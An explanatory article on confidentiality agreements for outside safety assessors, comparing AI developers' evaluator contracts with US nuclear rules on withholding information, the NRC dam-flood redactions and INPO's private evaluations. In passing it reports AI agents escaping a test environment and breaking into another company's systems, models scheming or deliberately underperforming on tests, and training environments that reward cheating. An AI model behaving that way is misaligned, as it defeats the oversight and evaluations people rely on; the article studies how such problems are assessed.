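# Confidentiality terms for independent auditors of proprietary safety data in high-risk industries

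## Outside assessors and what a confidentiality agreement does

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract under which someone receives non-public information and accepts limits on how they may use it and whom they may tell. Companies sign these agreements with suppliers, lenders and possible buyers, and also with outsiders who check the safety of a dangerous technology, such as the most capable AI systems. Agreements with safety assessors also affect the public, because they limit what people can learn about a risk they bear.

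Companies in high-risk industries own much of the evidence about their safety. A reactor operator keeps the maintenance history of its pumps, and an AI developer keeps the logs of what its models did during training and inside the company. An outsider can study the finished product and still miss most of this. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, monitors the AI agents at work inside the company. METR found weaknesses, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR thought some of them were very hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The people best placed to judge the risk have therefore often read material they are not allowed to share, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust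 their conclusions.

### Where the right to look comes from

An outside assessor is a person or organization that examines a company's safety without being employed by the company. Their positions vary widely, and the difference that matters most for confidentiality is the source of their access.

A regulator gets its access from the law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the operator cannot remove them by letting a contract lapse. An intervenor, meaning a citizen group, state or other party that contests a reactor application in a licensing hearing, gets access through the tribunal. The tribunal can issue a protective order, which lets named people read protected documents and use them only for that case. Peer reviewers get access through the industry's own arrangements.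 In the US nuclear industry, teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) review plants on behalf of the companies that run them.

A company may also invite an auditor or evaluator, whose access depends on the contract. METR's current work at Anthropic is an embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company for weeks or months with some of the access its staff have. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

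A legal duty to hold an audit does not by itself make an invited auditor a regulator. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, which requires large AI developers to retain a third party each year for an independent audit. The developer would still hire the auditor, who would work under terms both had signed unless the law also set those terms.

### Proprietary information and trade secrets

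Proprietary information is information that a company owns and keeps from competitors. Trade secrets are the proprietary information with the strongest legal protection. They have commercial value because they are secret, and their owner takes reasonable steps to protect them. A method for training a model can be a trade secret, while an internal test report that no rival would pay for may be proprietary without being a trade secret.

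Because of the requirement of reasonable steps, a company that shares its training methods with visitors without written limits weakens its claim that the methods are secret. It therefore has reason to ask for an NDA even from an assessor it trusts completely.

Neither definition depends on whether the information bears on safety, and the information they cover often does. Reuters quoted an unnamed person familiar with the negotiations who said that material the AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes and redactions. The practice environments in which developers train their models are an example. Charnock and colleagues want assessors to sample these environments, because a badly designed one can reward a model for cheating, but also list them among the valuable property that an assessor might take.

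Companies may also keep information secret because it could help someone cause harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and mentions this separately from commercially sensitive matters such as computing power and training. Similarly, a description of a gap in a plant's fence could be very useful to a saboteur even if it has no value to a competitor. The NRC has its own test for which documents may stay secret, but the parties to a private contract can define confidential information almost however they like.

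### The parts of an agreement

The definition of confidential information usually comes first, and most of the contract's effect depends on it. It can cover a list of marked documents, or everything non-public that the assessor sees or hears. If it also covers material the assessor derives from the documents, such as notes, counts and conclusions, the company has a claim over the findings as well as the evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to limit the scope of their NDAs as part of making assessments transparent.

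A permitted-use clause limits what the auditor may use the information for, usually to the engagement only. A strict clause prevents an auditor who works with several AI companies from carrying information from one to another, a worry recorded in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). But it also prevents the auditor from using that experience to spot common problems and spread good practice, which the paper counts as a benefit of outside auditing.

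Security measures guard against carelessness and theft, which a confidentiality agreement cannot prevent. Charnock and colleagues list company-managed devices, escorts, activity logs, bans on offsite copies, and rules for keeping or deleting the assessor's notes. They suggest that a company may show assessors more on site if some of these measures assure it that nothing will leave the building. They also warn that too much company control over the notes can undermine the assessor's independence.

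Publication terms range from total silence about the review to a detailed public report, with various forms of company approval or redaction (the removal of particular passages) in between. People easily confuse how long access lasts with how long the duty of silence lasts. Access may last days or months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces four months of work inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, by a team of six. The duty of silence commonly continues for years afterwards, and for trade secrets often for as long as the secret lasts. An assessor who has to delete all notes when access ends may find it hard to defend a finding later.

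Most agreements exempt information that was already public, that the recipient already knew, or that came lawfully from someone else. They generally also allow disclosure when the law compels it, often after the recipient warns the company so that it can ask a court for protection. Charnock and colleagues would add an explicit statement that whistleblowing rights survive the contract. The exception for compelled disclosure helps only when an authority already knows enough to demand the information, and it does not permit the assessor to contact an authority unprompted.

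The company's remedies for a breach are to end the access, sue for damages, or ask a court to block a disclosure. Brundage and colleagues support real sanctions, including professional ones, in exchange for deep access. But the threat of sanctions can also deter disclosures that the agreement allows, because a small nonprofit that is unsure whether a sentence in its report breaches the agreement has good reason to cut it. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

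### Three flows of information

Together these clauses govern the flow of information from the company to the assessor, from the assessor to a public authority, and from the assessor to the public. An assessor's "access" usually refers only to the first of these. An invented example shows how much access can leave undecided about the other two.

Suppose a company claims that its staff review every serious safety alarm within a day. It hires an auditor and hands over 40 complete, unedited incident records. The auditor finds that staff missed the deadline in 9 of the 40 cases. Under the contract, the records and anything the auditor derives from them are confidential. The auditor may use them only to prepare a report for the company, may publish only text that the company has approved, and may speak to an authority only when legally compelled to.

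The auditor has seen everything the company promised to show. Nobody has told the regulator about the nine late reviews, so it has no reason to demand the records. The public reads that an independent auditor examined 40 incident records, which is true, and most readers will take it as good news.

The contract could instead define confidential information to include the technical details in the records but not totals, allow the auditor to report serious findings to a named regulator, and limit the company's control over the text to removing listed secrets. With these three changes, the public could learn that the company missed its own deadline in 9 of 40 cases, without any record leaving the building. A competitor would gain almost nothing from that number. The company would lose the ability to keep an embarrassing fact quiet. That interest is different from protecting a trade secret, though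 the original contract served both.

Sharing information with an authority deserves separate treatment because the usual argument for secrecy is weaker there. Rivals learn nothing when a regulator reads a file, provided that the regulator can keep it confidential. Legal exposure remains a real objection, since incident reports and board minutes may become subject to compelled disclosure once a company has shared them, as Charnock and colleagues point out. AI assessments have often left undefined how this sharing should work. Charnock and colleagues read METR's public report on its March 2026 pilot as describing no formal procedure for what would happen if Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Anthropic did act quickly on some of the serious findings, so the pilot did not show what would have happened if it had refused.

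### Auditing as a proposal and as a practice

An audit is generally a check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, using evidence the company holds. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave a more demanding definition for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously verifying developers' claims about safety and security, and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information", so confidentiality is part of the definition. They argue that openness alone is not enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, and that a company's own assurances are not enough either.

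Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nothing fully met this definition at the end of 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. When developers gave more access, they did so under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and regulators and the public rarely saw the terms on scope, access and publication. Some developers did not name their outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues conclude that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information.

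Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments. Where they found no published source, they relied on their own experience, which was almost unavoidable because the contracts are secret. But the developers' own trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the same division of power in more favourable terms. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the developer to decide both when assessors come in and how deeply they look.

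WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, says that independent work often needs at least 20.

The clearest case on scope and publication is the investigation of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external inquiry. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions settled beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. The original plan was for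 two days, but OpenAI agreed to further visits when the investigators needed to clear up questions in their drafts. A developer's influence over timing can therefore work in the assessor's favour, though the extra visits still required OpenAI's agreement.

### The two harms

Confidentiality terms exist to prevent leaks, which are a real danger. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access to a model has allowed people to extract training data or copy the model's abilities into another one. An assessor working inside the company sees far more than someone with query access. Damages paid after a breach do not restore secrecy, and a leaked file that describes a way past the company's safeguards also harms people outside the company.

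The drawback is that outsiders cannot test the assurance they are given. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare announcement that a review took place may create a false sense of security. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar gap in financial auditing, where the public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, although the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. Even the improved contract in the example does not fully prevent this problem. If the company had 400 incidents and picked the 40 records itself, readers would learn very little about the other 360 from "9 out of 40", even though the figure looks exact. They would need to know the total and who chose the sample, but a broad definition of confidential information can cover both facts.

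The company that negotiates the contract is the first to suffer from a leak. The people who may rely on an empty assurance, such as users, neighbours of a plant and legislators, normally take no part in the negotiations. This gives some reason to expect privately negotiated terms to guard against leaks more carefully than against empty assurances, even when everyone involved means well.

Reducing one of the two harms does not always increase the other by the same amount. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits in which they varied the auditor's access to a model's interior, number of queries and computing power. More queries and computing power improved estimates of whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, and did so more than deeper access did. Access to the interior was decisive, however, for catching a developer that passes off a false response as the model's real one. These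 were controlled experiments with small purpose-built models in both tasks, so they are not direct evidence about incident logs or staff interviews. Still, they suggest asking what an assessor needs to see to check a given safety claim, since in some cases a company could withhold its most valuable secrets without making the assessment much less accurate.

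## What counts as confidential, and who decides

A company can withhold its most valuable secrets without undermining an assessment only if someone first separates them from the rest of the file. This is hard because companies and agencies keep safety information confidential for at least three reasons, and all three can apply to a single page.

### Competition, danger and embarrassment

Companies may want to keep safety data confidential for three reasons. The first is harm to competition. A vendor that spent years developing a computer model of reactor fuel loses much of that investment if rivals can download the model from a public docket, and after one such loss it will probably disclose as little as the law allows. The second is that someone could use the information to cause harm, for example by learning where there is a gap in a plant's fence. The third is embarrassment, such as over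 a missed deadline or a warning that went unanswered for years.

Embarrassment can seriously harm a company, since customers may leave and managers may lose their jobs. But the harm comes from people learning something true about a risk, which is what an assessment is for. A company that openly gave embarrassment as its reason for secrecy would be arguing against having an assessor at all. So people usually defend secrecy by citing competition or danger, and an official whose real worry is embarrassment has to cite one of these instead.

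A rough way to distinguish the reasons for confidentiality is to ask what a rival or a saboteur would do with the page. A rival would use the fuel model immediately. Neither could do much with the hypothetical auditor's finding that 9 of 40 reviews were late.

### The NRC's rule, step by step

US nuclear regulation has a written procedure for claims of commercial secrecy in 10 CFR 2.390, *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding* (text as of July 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations). The rule covers documents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds, including those that reactor owners and their suppliers submit.

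Final NRC records on licensing, enforcement and rulemaking are open to the public unless they fall into one of nine exempt categories, which include classified matters, personnel files and confidential commercial information. In *The Use of Non-Public Information in the NRC Licensing Process* (2021), Ray Kuyler, a lawyer at the reactor vendor Westinghouse who was giving his own views, calls this a presumption of disclosure. He dates the original rule to 1956, ten years before Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act.

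A company that wants the NRC to withhold commercial information must ask when it submits the document. It must mark each page that contains the information and note the ground for withholding next to the passage. The NRC does not have to search unmarked pages for confidential information and may publish those pages.

The company must also supply an affidavit that identifies the passages, gives the ground for withholding them and states the specific harm that publication would cause. It must be signed by an officer or senior manager whom the company has specifically assigned to review the information. The signature must come from the owner of the information, so a plant operator cannot sign for the vendor whose design it uses.

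According to Kuyler, companies put the proprietary passages in square brackets, with code letters that link each passage to a ground in the affidavit. The NRC often requires a second version without the bracketed text. Readers of that version can see where text was removed and roughly why the company wanted it withheld.

The NRC then decides whether the information really is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. It considers four factors:

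- whether the owner has held the information in confidence;
- whether the owner customarily holds that type of information in confidence and, unless the company volunteered it, whether there is a rational basis for doing so;
- whether the NRC received it in confidence;
- whether it is available in public sources.

None of the four concerns safety. The exception for volunteered information follows a 1992 court decision, *Critical Mass*.

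Even when information passes this test, the NRC must still decide whether the public's right to know the bases for, and effects of, a proposed action outweighs the company's concern for its competitive position. In principle, the NRC could publish a trade secret if nobody could otherwise understand why it had licensed a reactor. It can also withhold a document from the public while letting the parties to a hearing inspect it under a protective order.

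If the NRC refuses a request for confidentiality, it gives written reasons and a date on which it will publish the document. The company may then ask for the document back, and Kuyler writes that the refusal notice typically allows 30 days for this. But the NRC keeps any document that forms part of the basis for an official decision, so a company cannot withdraw evidence that helped it win a licence. The NRC also keeps documents that someone has requested under the Freedom of Information Act, that its investigators obtained, that an advisory committee received, or that the commissioners relied on in an open meeting.

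Some companies wanted a trial period before submission, with an absolute right to take a document back if the NRC would not protect it. The NRC rejected this in *Availability of Official Records* (2003), a notice on changes to an earlier version of the rule. It argued that a document becomes an agency record when it arrives, and that a court had already rejected a similar scheme at another agency.

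The weighing of interests has been weaker in practice than it sounds. In the same notice, the NRC stressed that it had "rarely, if ever" released proprietary information over the objection of the company that submitted it. It also defined the public interest narrowly, as learning what the government is doing and why, and excluded other benefits people might draw from the information. The NRC was reassuring companies that feared disclosure, so it had reason to emphasise its restraint. Still, Kuyler quoted the same sentence 18 years later, and the refusals he mentions concerned information that was already public or that the owner had not really kept secret.

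According to the NRC, most of the useful work happens when the company and the agency's staff negotiate. They continue until the real secrets are protected and enough of the rest is public for people to understand what the agency did. The company must mark and justify each passage it wants withheld, which gives the staff specific claims to challenge.

### Argus Leader and the end of the competitive harm test

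Until November 2025, the NRC also considered a fifth factor, whether publication was likely to cause substantial harm to the owner's competitive position. It deleted this factor because of a Supreme Court ruling in a case about food stamps. In applying it, the NRC had considered the value of the information, how much the owner had spent developing it, and how easily others could duplicate it. This factor did more than any of the others to distinguish competitive harm from embarrassment.

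The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agency records. Its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2019, began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food-stamp payments per year. The lower courts applied a 1974 test that treated such information as confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. After a two-day trial, the district court found that some harm was possible but could not call it substantial, so it ordered disclosure.

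The Supreme Court reversed, 6–3. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed the act in 1966, and that the text did not require competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The majority left open whether the assurance is necessary.

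Under this reading, a company makes commercial information confidential largely by keeping it private. An internal record of safety failures can qualify as easily as a valuable design, because few companies publish their failures. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices who dissented in part, agreed that "substantial competitive harm" was too strict a test. But he still wanted proof of genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests, and said that embarrassment alone should not be enough. He feared that the public would lose information for reasons no better than "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia".

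Breyer's test is not entirely clear, though. One of his examples of serious harm was a disclosure that discourages customers from using a firm's products, and a record of safety failures could easily do that. Some earlier courts had counted only harm from competitors using the information. The majority replied that Breyer's test had no basis in the text either. It added that companies may cooperate more readily with the government if they trust it to protect their information.

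A harm requirement has since returned through the Freedom of Information Act, which now also obliges agencies to show that disclosure would foreseeably harm an interest that an exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), summarised by Justia, a federal appeals court applied this requirement to Exemption 4 and held that the protected interests are the submitting company's commercial or financial interests. The court rejected the government's argument that a loss of confidentiality is harm enough, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in its note *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*. The plaintiff, who wanted files on a drug's accelerated approval, still lost. *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, argues that *Argus Leader* made it easier for firms to hide damaging information and that two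 later appeals-court decisions can reduce this effect.

The NRC removed its fifth factor in *Streamlining Select Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2025) without asking for public comment, and reported that it had found no disadvantage in dropping the requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025), another law firm's commentary, points out that a company must still state in its affidavit what harm publication would do, and that the NRC must still weigh the competitive concern against the public interest. But the company no longer has to explain what the information cost to develop or how easily a rival could copy it, so the NRC may have less evidence when it weighs the two.

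*Argus Leader* concerns records in the government's hands. It does not govern a contract between a company and a private assessor.

### The definitions in OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors. OpenAI calls them "illustrative", so they show the kind of terms it uses, not what any particular assessor signed. Publishing them was still a step towards openness, because outsiders rarely see such terms.

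The main definition covers any information about OpenAI's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research that an assessor receives or gains access to while doing the work, whether or not OpenAI marks it as confidential. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the assessor's own work product, such as a count of failures in a set of logs. The assessor may use this work product for research and non-commercial publication only with OpenAI's written approval.

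A separate clause adds OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the proposed publication date, and the clause mentions "versions and snapshots". OpenAI gives assessors early checkpoints, which may differ from the version it later releases. On a plain reading, results from an early checkpoint can stay confidential even after the finished model is public.

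The same applies to "helpful-only" models, which OpenAI trains to answer any request, however harmful, so that testers can see what a model can do without its safeguards. OpenAI has good reason not to release such a model, and some of its answers would be dangerous to publish, but the clause also covers simple pass rates.

In another excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The duty therefore expires at different times for documents that an assessor receives in March and in June. Because nothing has to be labeled, the assessor may also have to work out alone which documents are trade secrets. Disclosing one by mistake would breach the contract, so a cautious assessor would treat nearly everything as permanently confidential.

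It is also unclear whether the two-year limit applies to the broad definition. The definition refers to a "Supplier", while the time limit comes from a passage about a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so the two provisions may belong to different kinds of agreement.

The excerpts contain the usual exemptions, but an assessor who claims to have already had the information must prove it. Under the NRC's rule, the company that wants secrecy bears the burden of proof.

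OpenAI says it tries to enable publication, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after OpenAI reviewed them. A company also has an understandable reason to define confidential information broadly, because it cannot predict everything an assessor will see, and omitting a category could expose a trade secret. A broad definition may do little damage if the company readily permits publication. But readers then depend on the company's willingness to give permission, which they cannot measure from the published reports.

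### The two regimes compared

| | NRC rule for commercial information | OpenAI's published excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Who claims secrecy | The owner of the information, passage by passage, when it submits the document | Nobody needs to make a claim, because the definition applies automatically |
| What must be shown | A specific statement of harm, and facts that satisfy the four factors | No harm; an assessor who relies on prior possession must prove it |
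| Who rules | The NRC, which gives written reasons if it refuses | OpenAI, by giving or refusing permission; a court if there is a lawsuit |
| Whether the claim is public | Usually visible as brackets in the public version | No; the terms of the agreement are confidential too |
| How long it lasts | No fixed end, though the NRC may later decide to disclose | Two years from disclosure in one excerpt; longer for trade secrets |

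The contract has the better term on duration, if the two-year limit applies. The NRC's rule is more useful to outsiders on the other points, mainly because a body other than the company has to agree that the information deserves protection. That advantage holds only if the regulator has no interest of its own in keeping the information secret.

### A flood report under a security label

The NRC's procedure is also much lighter for security information. According to its *Protection of Sensitive Information*, the agency protects information about a facility's physical and cyber security without requiring an affidavit. The eCFR text classifies certain correspondence about a plant's physical protection as commercial information, although the concern is sabotage rather than competition.

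In July 2011, four months after a tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, engineers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished a study of how upstream dam failures would affect US reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Has Failed to Adequately Address Flood Risks* counted 34 reactors, a third of the US fleet, that could face floods larger than they were designed to withstand. The NRC published the study, heavily redacted, in March 2012.

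The lead author, the risk engineer Richard Perkins, complained to the NRC's inspector general that September. In his letter, he alleged that the agency had deliberately mislabelled safety information as security information to conceal it (Perkins, 2012, *Flooding Nuclear Power Plants Close to Dams*). He wrote that the missing passages were general description or strictly about safety. He suggested that the staff wanted to avoid embarrassment, because the passages showed that the NRC had long known of the problem and had failed to act properly on it.

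In The Hill's *Nuclear engineer accuses regulators of safety cover-up*, NRC spokesman Eliot Brenner responded that the agency could not discuss the reasons for the redactions. He said it had coordinated them with the Department of Homeland Security, the Army Corps of Engineers and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees many dams. The NRC's own page about the study, *Issue 204*, attributes the redactions to the sensitivity of some of the information and states that the analysis identified no immediate safety concerns.

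HuffPost's *Flood Threat To Nuclear Plants Covered Up By Regulators, NRC Whistleblower Claims* reports that the NRC had cited both proprietary commercial information and danger to people's lives. It also quotes a second NRC engineer, who asked for anonymity and claimed that Homeland Security had agreed to an unredacted release. The engineer argued that if terrorists could really exploit the weakness, the NRC should have moved quickly to fix it, but had not.

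Emails from 2011 show that NRC officials disagreed about the label before the study was finished. In April one official wrote that anything about flooding from dam breaks was for official use only because of how Homeland Security had evaluated such infrastructure (Wilson and Perkins, 2011, *QUO Status of Dam Failure Analysis Report*). In June Stapleton, the agency's information security chief, called the document "a pure engineering and safety analysis" and had no objection to publishing it (Stapleton, 2011, *Review of handling of information re*). He reported that FERC had agreed by telephone, but he was still waiting for an email to confirm this. Material copied from FERC's restricted documents, he added, would be a different matter.

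The April email is evidence that nobody invented the security concern after seeing the finished study. The June email suggests that a competent official could review the same work and see no need for the label. Neither email shows why the NRC eventually removed particular passages, and Perkins's account of the motive remains an allegation.

Readers can partly check this against the study itself. *Screening Analysis Report for the Proposed Generic Issue on Flooding* (Perkins, Bensi and colleagues, 2011) discusses the Oconee plant in South Carolina, which lies below the Jocassee Dam. Some of the gaps in the public version appear where the text covers flood levels and the sequence of events after a dam failure, information that someone choosing a dam to attack could use.

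Other gaps are harder to explain this way. The public version gives the operator's estimate of how likely the dam is to fail by itself and shows that the NRC's estimate was about ten times higher, but the passage that should introduce the NRC's figure is missing. The odds of an accidental failure would be of little use to a saboteur. The missing passage may include something more sensitive, but outsiders cannot check.

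The NRC staff reviewed the study again in November 2024, this time under FERC's category of critical electric infrastructure information, and kept the original redactions, made 13 years earlier under a different label.

When a company claims commercial confidentiality, the NRC usually weighs the company's interests against the public's. Here the NRC had written the study, held the records that Perkins considered embarrassing, and decided what to withhold. Consulting other agencies was a partial safeguard, since they had less reason to protect the NRC's reputation. But the NRC consulted them about what was sensitive, and nobody outside government could see their advice.

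### AI training details as both asset and evidence

In the flood study, an editor could try to separate flood heights from failure rates. This may be harder with details of how a company trained an AI model, because the same detail can be commercially valuable, dangerous and important as evidence.

One example comes from gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that others could do with it by training it further for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking. OpenAI then spent several weeks sharing test results and details of this training with outside assessors, who reviewed the method and recommended changes.

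A rival might learn something from the details of how OpenAI tried to make its model dangerous, and a malicious user could use them as instructions. The details are also the evidence for OpenAI's conclusion about the risk, because a weak attempt would make the model look safer than it is. If the attempt had been weak, the details would also have embarrassed OpenAI.

Both regimes would probably classify the training details as confidential. The details fit OpenAI's definition, and they would pass the NRC's four factors as long as OpenAI had kept them private and handed them over in confidence. The regimes differ on the surrounding text. Suppose an assessor had written that the training run was too short to support the conclusion. OpenAI's definition covers that sentence as work product. Under a procedure like the NRC's, OpenAI would have to bracket the sentence, have a senior manager state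 what harm its disclosure would do, and convince someone else of that harm. That would be difficult, since a rival or an attacker would gain little from reading it.

OpenAI separated some of the criticism from the details. It changed the training after the assessors' feedback, recorded which recommendations it had adopted in its paper and in the document accompanying the release, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is good evidence that a company can publish criticism of its methods without disclosing all the details behind them. It is weaker evidence about other models, because OpenAI was releasing this model's weights anyway and decided for itself what to record.

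Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, are harder to separate. OpenAI gave several assessors direct access to them and reports that this helped identify cases where a model was scheming or deliberately underperforming on a test. The evidence in such cases is often the exact wording, so if an assessor can publish only a paraphrase, readers have to trust the assessor's interpretation.

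A large archive of traces could help a competitor train its own model, so OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to protect it. A dozen sentences that show a model planning to fail a test would be of little use to that competitor. But if they came from an unreleased model, OpenAI's definition of confidential information would make them just as confidential as the whole archive.

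## Whether secrecy makes companies more open with reviewers

There is a serious argument for using secrecy to protect companies from embarrassment, even though that is the least respectable reason for it. People who expect a reviewer's report to become public will hide their worst problems from the reviewer. If they expect the report to stay private, they may talk, and the company may then fix problems that nobody would otherwise have found, which would leave the public safer but less informed.

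This candour argument has three premises:

1. Companies and their staff disclose more when reports stay private.
2. Reviewers therefore find problems that they would otherwise miss.
3. Companies correct what the reviewers find, even though the public never hears about it.

Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. Operators may speak freely to a reviewer who does not understand what they are describing, and a chief executive may ignore an excellent report. The argument also requires private reviews to do better than open ones would, not just lead to some repairs, because publicity puts pressure on companies too.

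### INPO and its plant evaluations

The US nuclear industry has relied on the argument that secrecy makes companies more open with reviewers since soon after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that complying with regulations would not by itself make plants safe enough, and called on the utilities to write and enforce higher standards of their own. They responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a nonprofit to which every US operator belongs. Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office, described the result in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991).

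The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* explains that the scholar Joseph Rees grouped most of the commission's recommendations under management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience, and professionalism. These are hard for a regulator to impose, because it is harder to order managers to take an interest in how the control room runs than to order a utility to install a pump.

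In 1991 INPO evaluated each plant about once every 17 months. It used its own performance objectives, which were broader than the NRC's regulations and demanded more than the legal minimum. According to the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007) with INPO, INPO writes a report after each visit, the utility responds in writing on each area that needs improvement, and the next evaluation follows up on those responses.

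INPO has no legal authority over utilities, so it depends on peer pressure. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over one hundred interviews, Rees considers this a surprising success for self-regulation and portrays INPO as a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The companies are hostages of each other because a bad accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A utility therefore has a selfish reason to care how its neighbour runs a reactor, and INPO's president can use that when he writes to a failing utility's chairman.

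Insurance may add financial pressure. According to GAO, INPO gave its evaluation reports to member utilities and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a utility-sponsored group that covers damage to the utilities' property and part of the cost of replacement power during an outage. An insurer that reads a bad evaluation could raise the premium or refuse cover, though GAO did not say whether NEIL did either. The utilities' liability insurers, which would pay people harmed by a plant, did not receive the reports.

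### What the NRC may read

INPO lets the NRC read its plant evaluations on conditions that keep them out of the agency's files. NRC inspectors read them at the plant, and senior NRC staff can read them at INPO's offices in Atlanta. Under the rules GAO described, inspectors had to record that they had read each report, compare it with their own findings, and check that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety issues. They could not take a report away, copy it for colleagues, or use it as a basis for regulatory action. Since the Freedom of Information Act generally covers only records an agency holds, these rules also keep the evaluations from the public.

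Before August 1990, inspectors had much more discretion over which evaluations to read. The NRC tightened its rules after a congressional subcommittee complained that it had granted the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on the plant. In its answers to the subcommittee, the NRC called its own evaluations and INPO's "generally compatible", a claim that only people with access to INPO's reports could check.

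The NRC's agreement with INPO is not legally binding, so the NRC can depart from it whenever its duties require. But as long as the NRC follows the agreement, it mostly leaves INPO to get plants to fix the problems INPO finds. The NRC steps in only when a safety problem is significant and it has no other reasonable way to meet its legal responsibilities.

INPO also writes reports on individual events, such as equipment failures, that may hold lessons for other plants. It sends copies to the NRC, which treats them as proprietary. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to issue a public information notice because INPO had already alerted the industry. The NRC issued about 90 notices a year. One of the missing notices would have described improper settings on relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system.

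The utilities still got the warnings, and many of the facts about the events were public in the reports that operators must file with the NRC. But the public did not learn that the NRC thought a problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out. The 2007 agreement partly meets this recommendation. The NRC may not drop a notice solely because INPO has covered the issue, but it may take that coverage into account.

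### *Critical Mass*: a candour argument without testimony

The most important lawsuit over INPO's secrecy concerned its event reports, not its plant evaluations. INPO had shared the reports with the NRC since 1982 on condition that the agency not pass them on without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, and the group sued.

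The case took eight years because the judges disagreed about how much the government had to prove. In 1986 the trial judge ruled for the NRC. He acknowledged that the agency could force its licensees to hand over the reports, but thought reports obtained that way would be less candid, less accurate and less timely. An appeals panel reversed him in 1987 and asked for evidence. The Justice Department's *FOIA Update* noted that the NRC now had to show precisely how disclosure would impair its ability to get such reports in future.

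The trial judge ruled for the NRC again in 1990, and a panel reversed him again in 1991. This time the panel asked for testimony from working-level employees on whether confidentiality affected their willingness to speak to INPO's analysts. That was the right question for testing the first premise, because even without confidentiality a utility may keep sending its reports while a mechanic who knows about a skipped inspection says nothing.

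The full D.C. Circuit threw out the 1991 decision before anyone had answered the question. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it voted seven to four to treat information that companies must give the government differently from information they volunteer. For compelled information, it kept the 1974 test, which protected information if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or impair the government's ability to obtain such information in the future. It treated volunteered commercial information as confidential if the owner would not customarily release that kind of information to the public.

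Judge Buckley reasoned that suppliers of information will in all likelihood stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences. He called this "a matter of common sense", so the NRC no longer had to prove it in each case. The reports met the new test and stayed secret.

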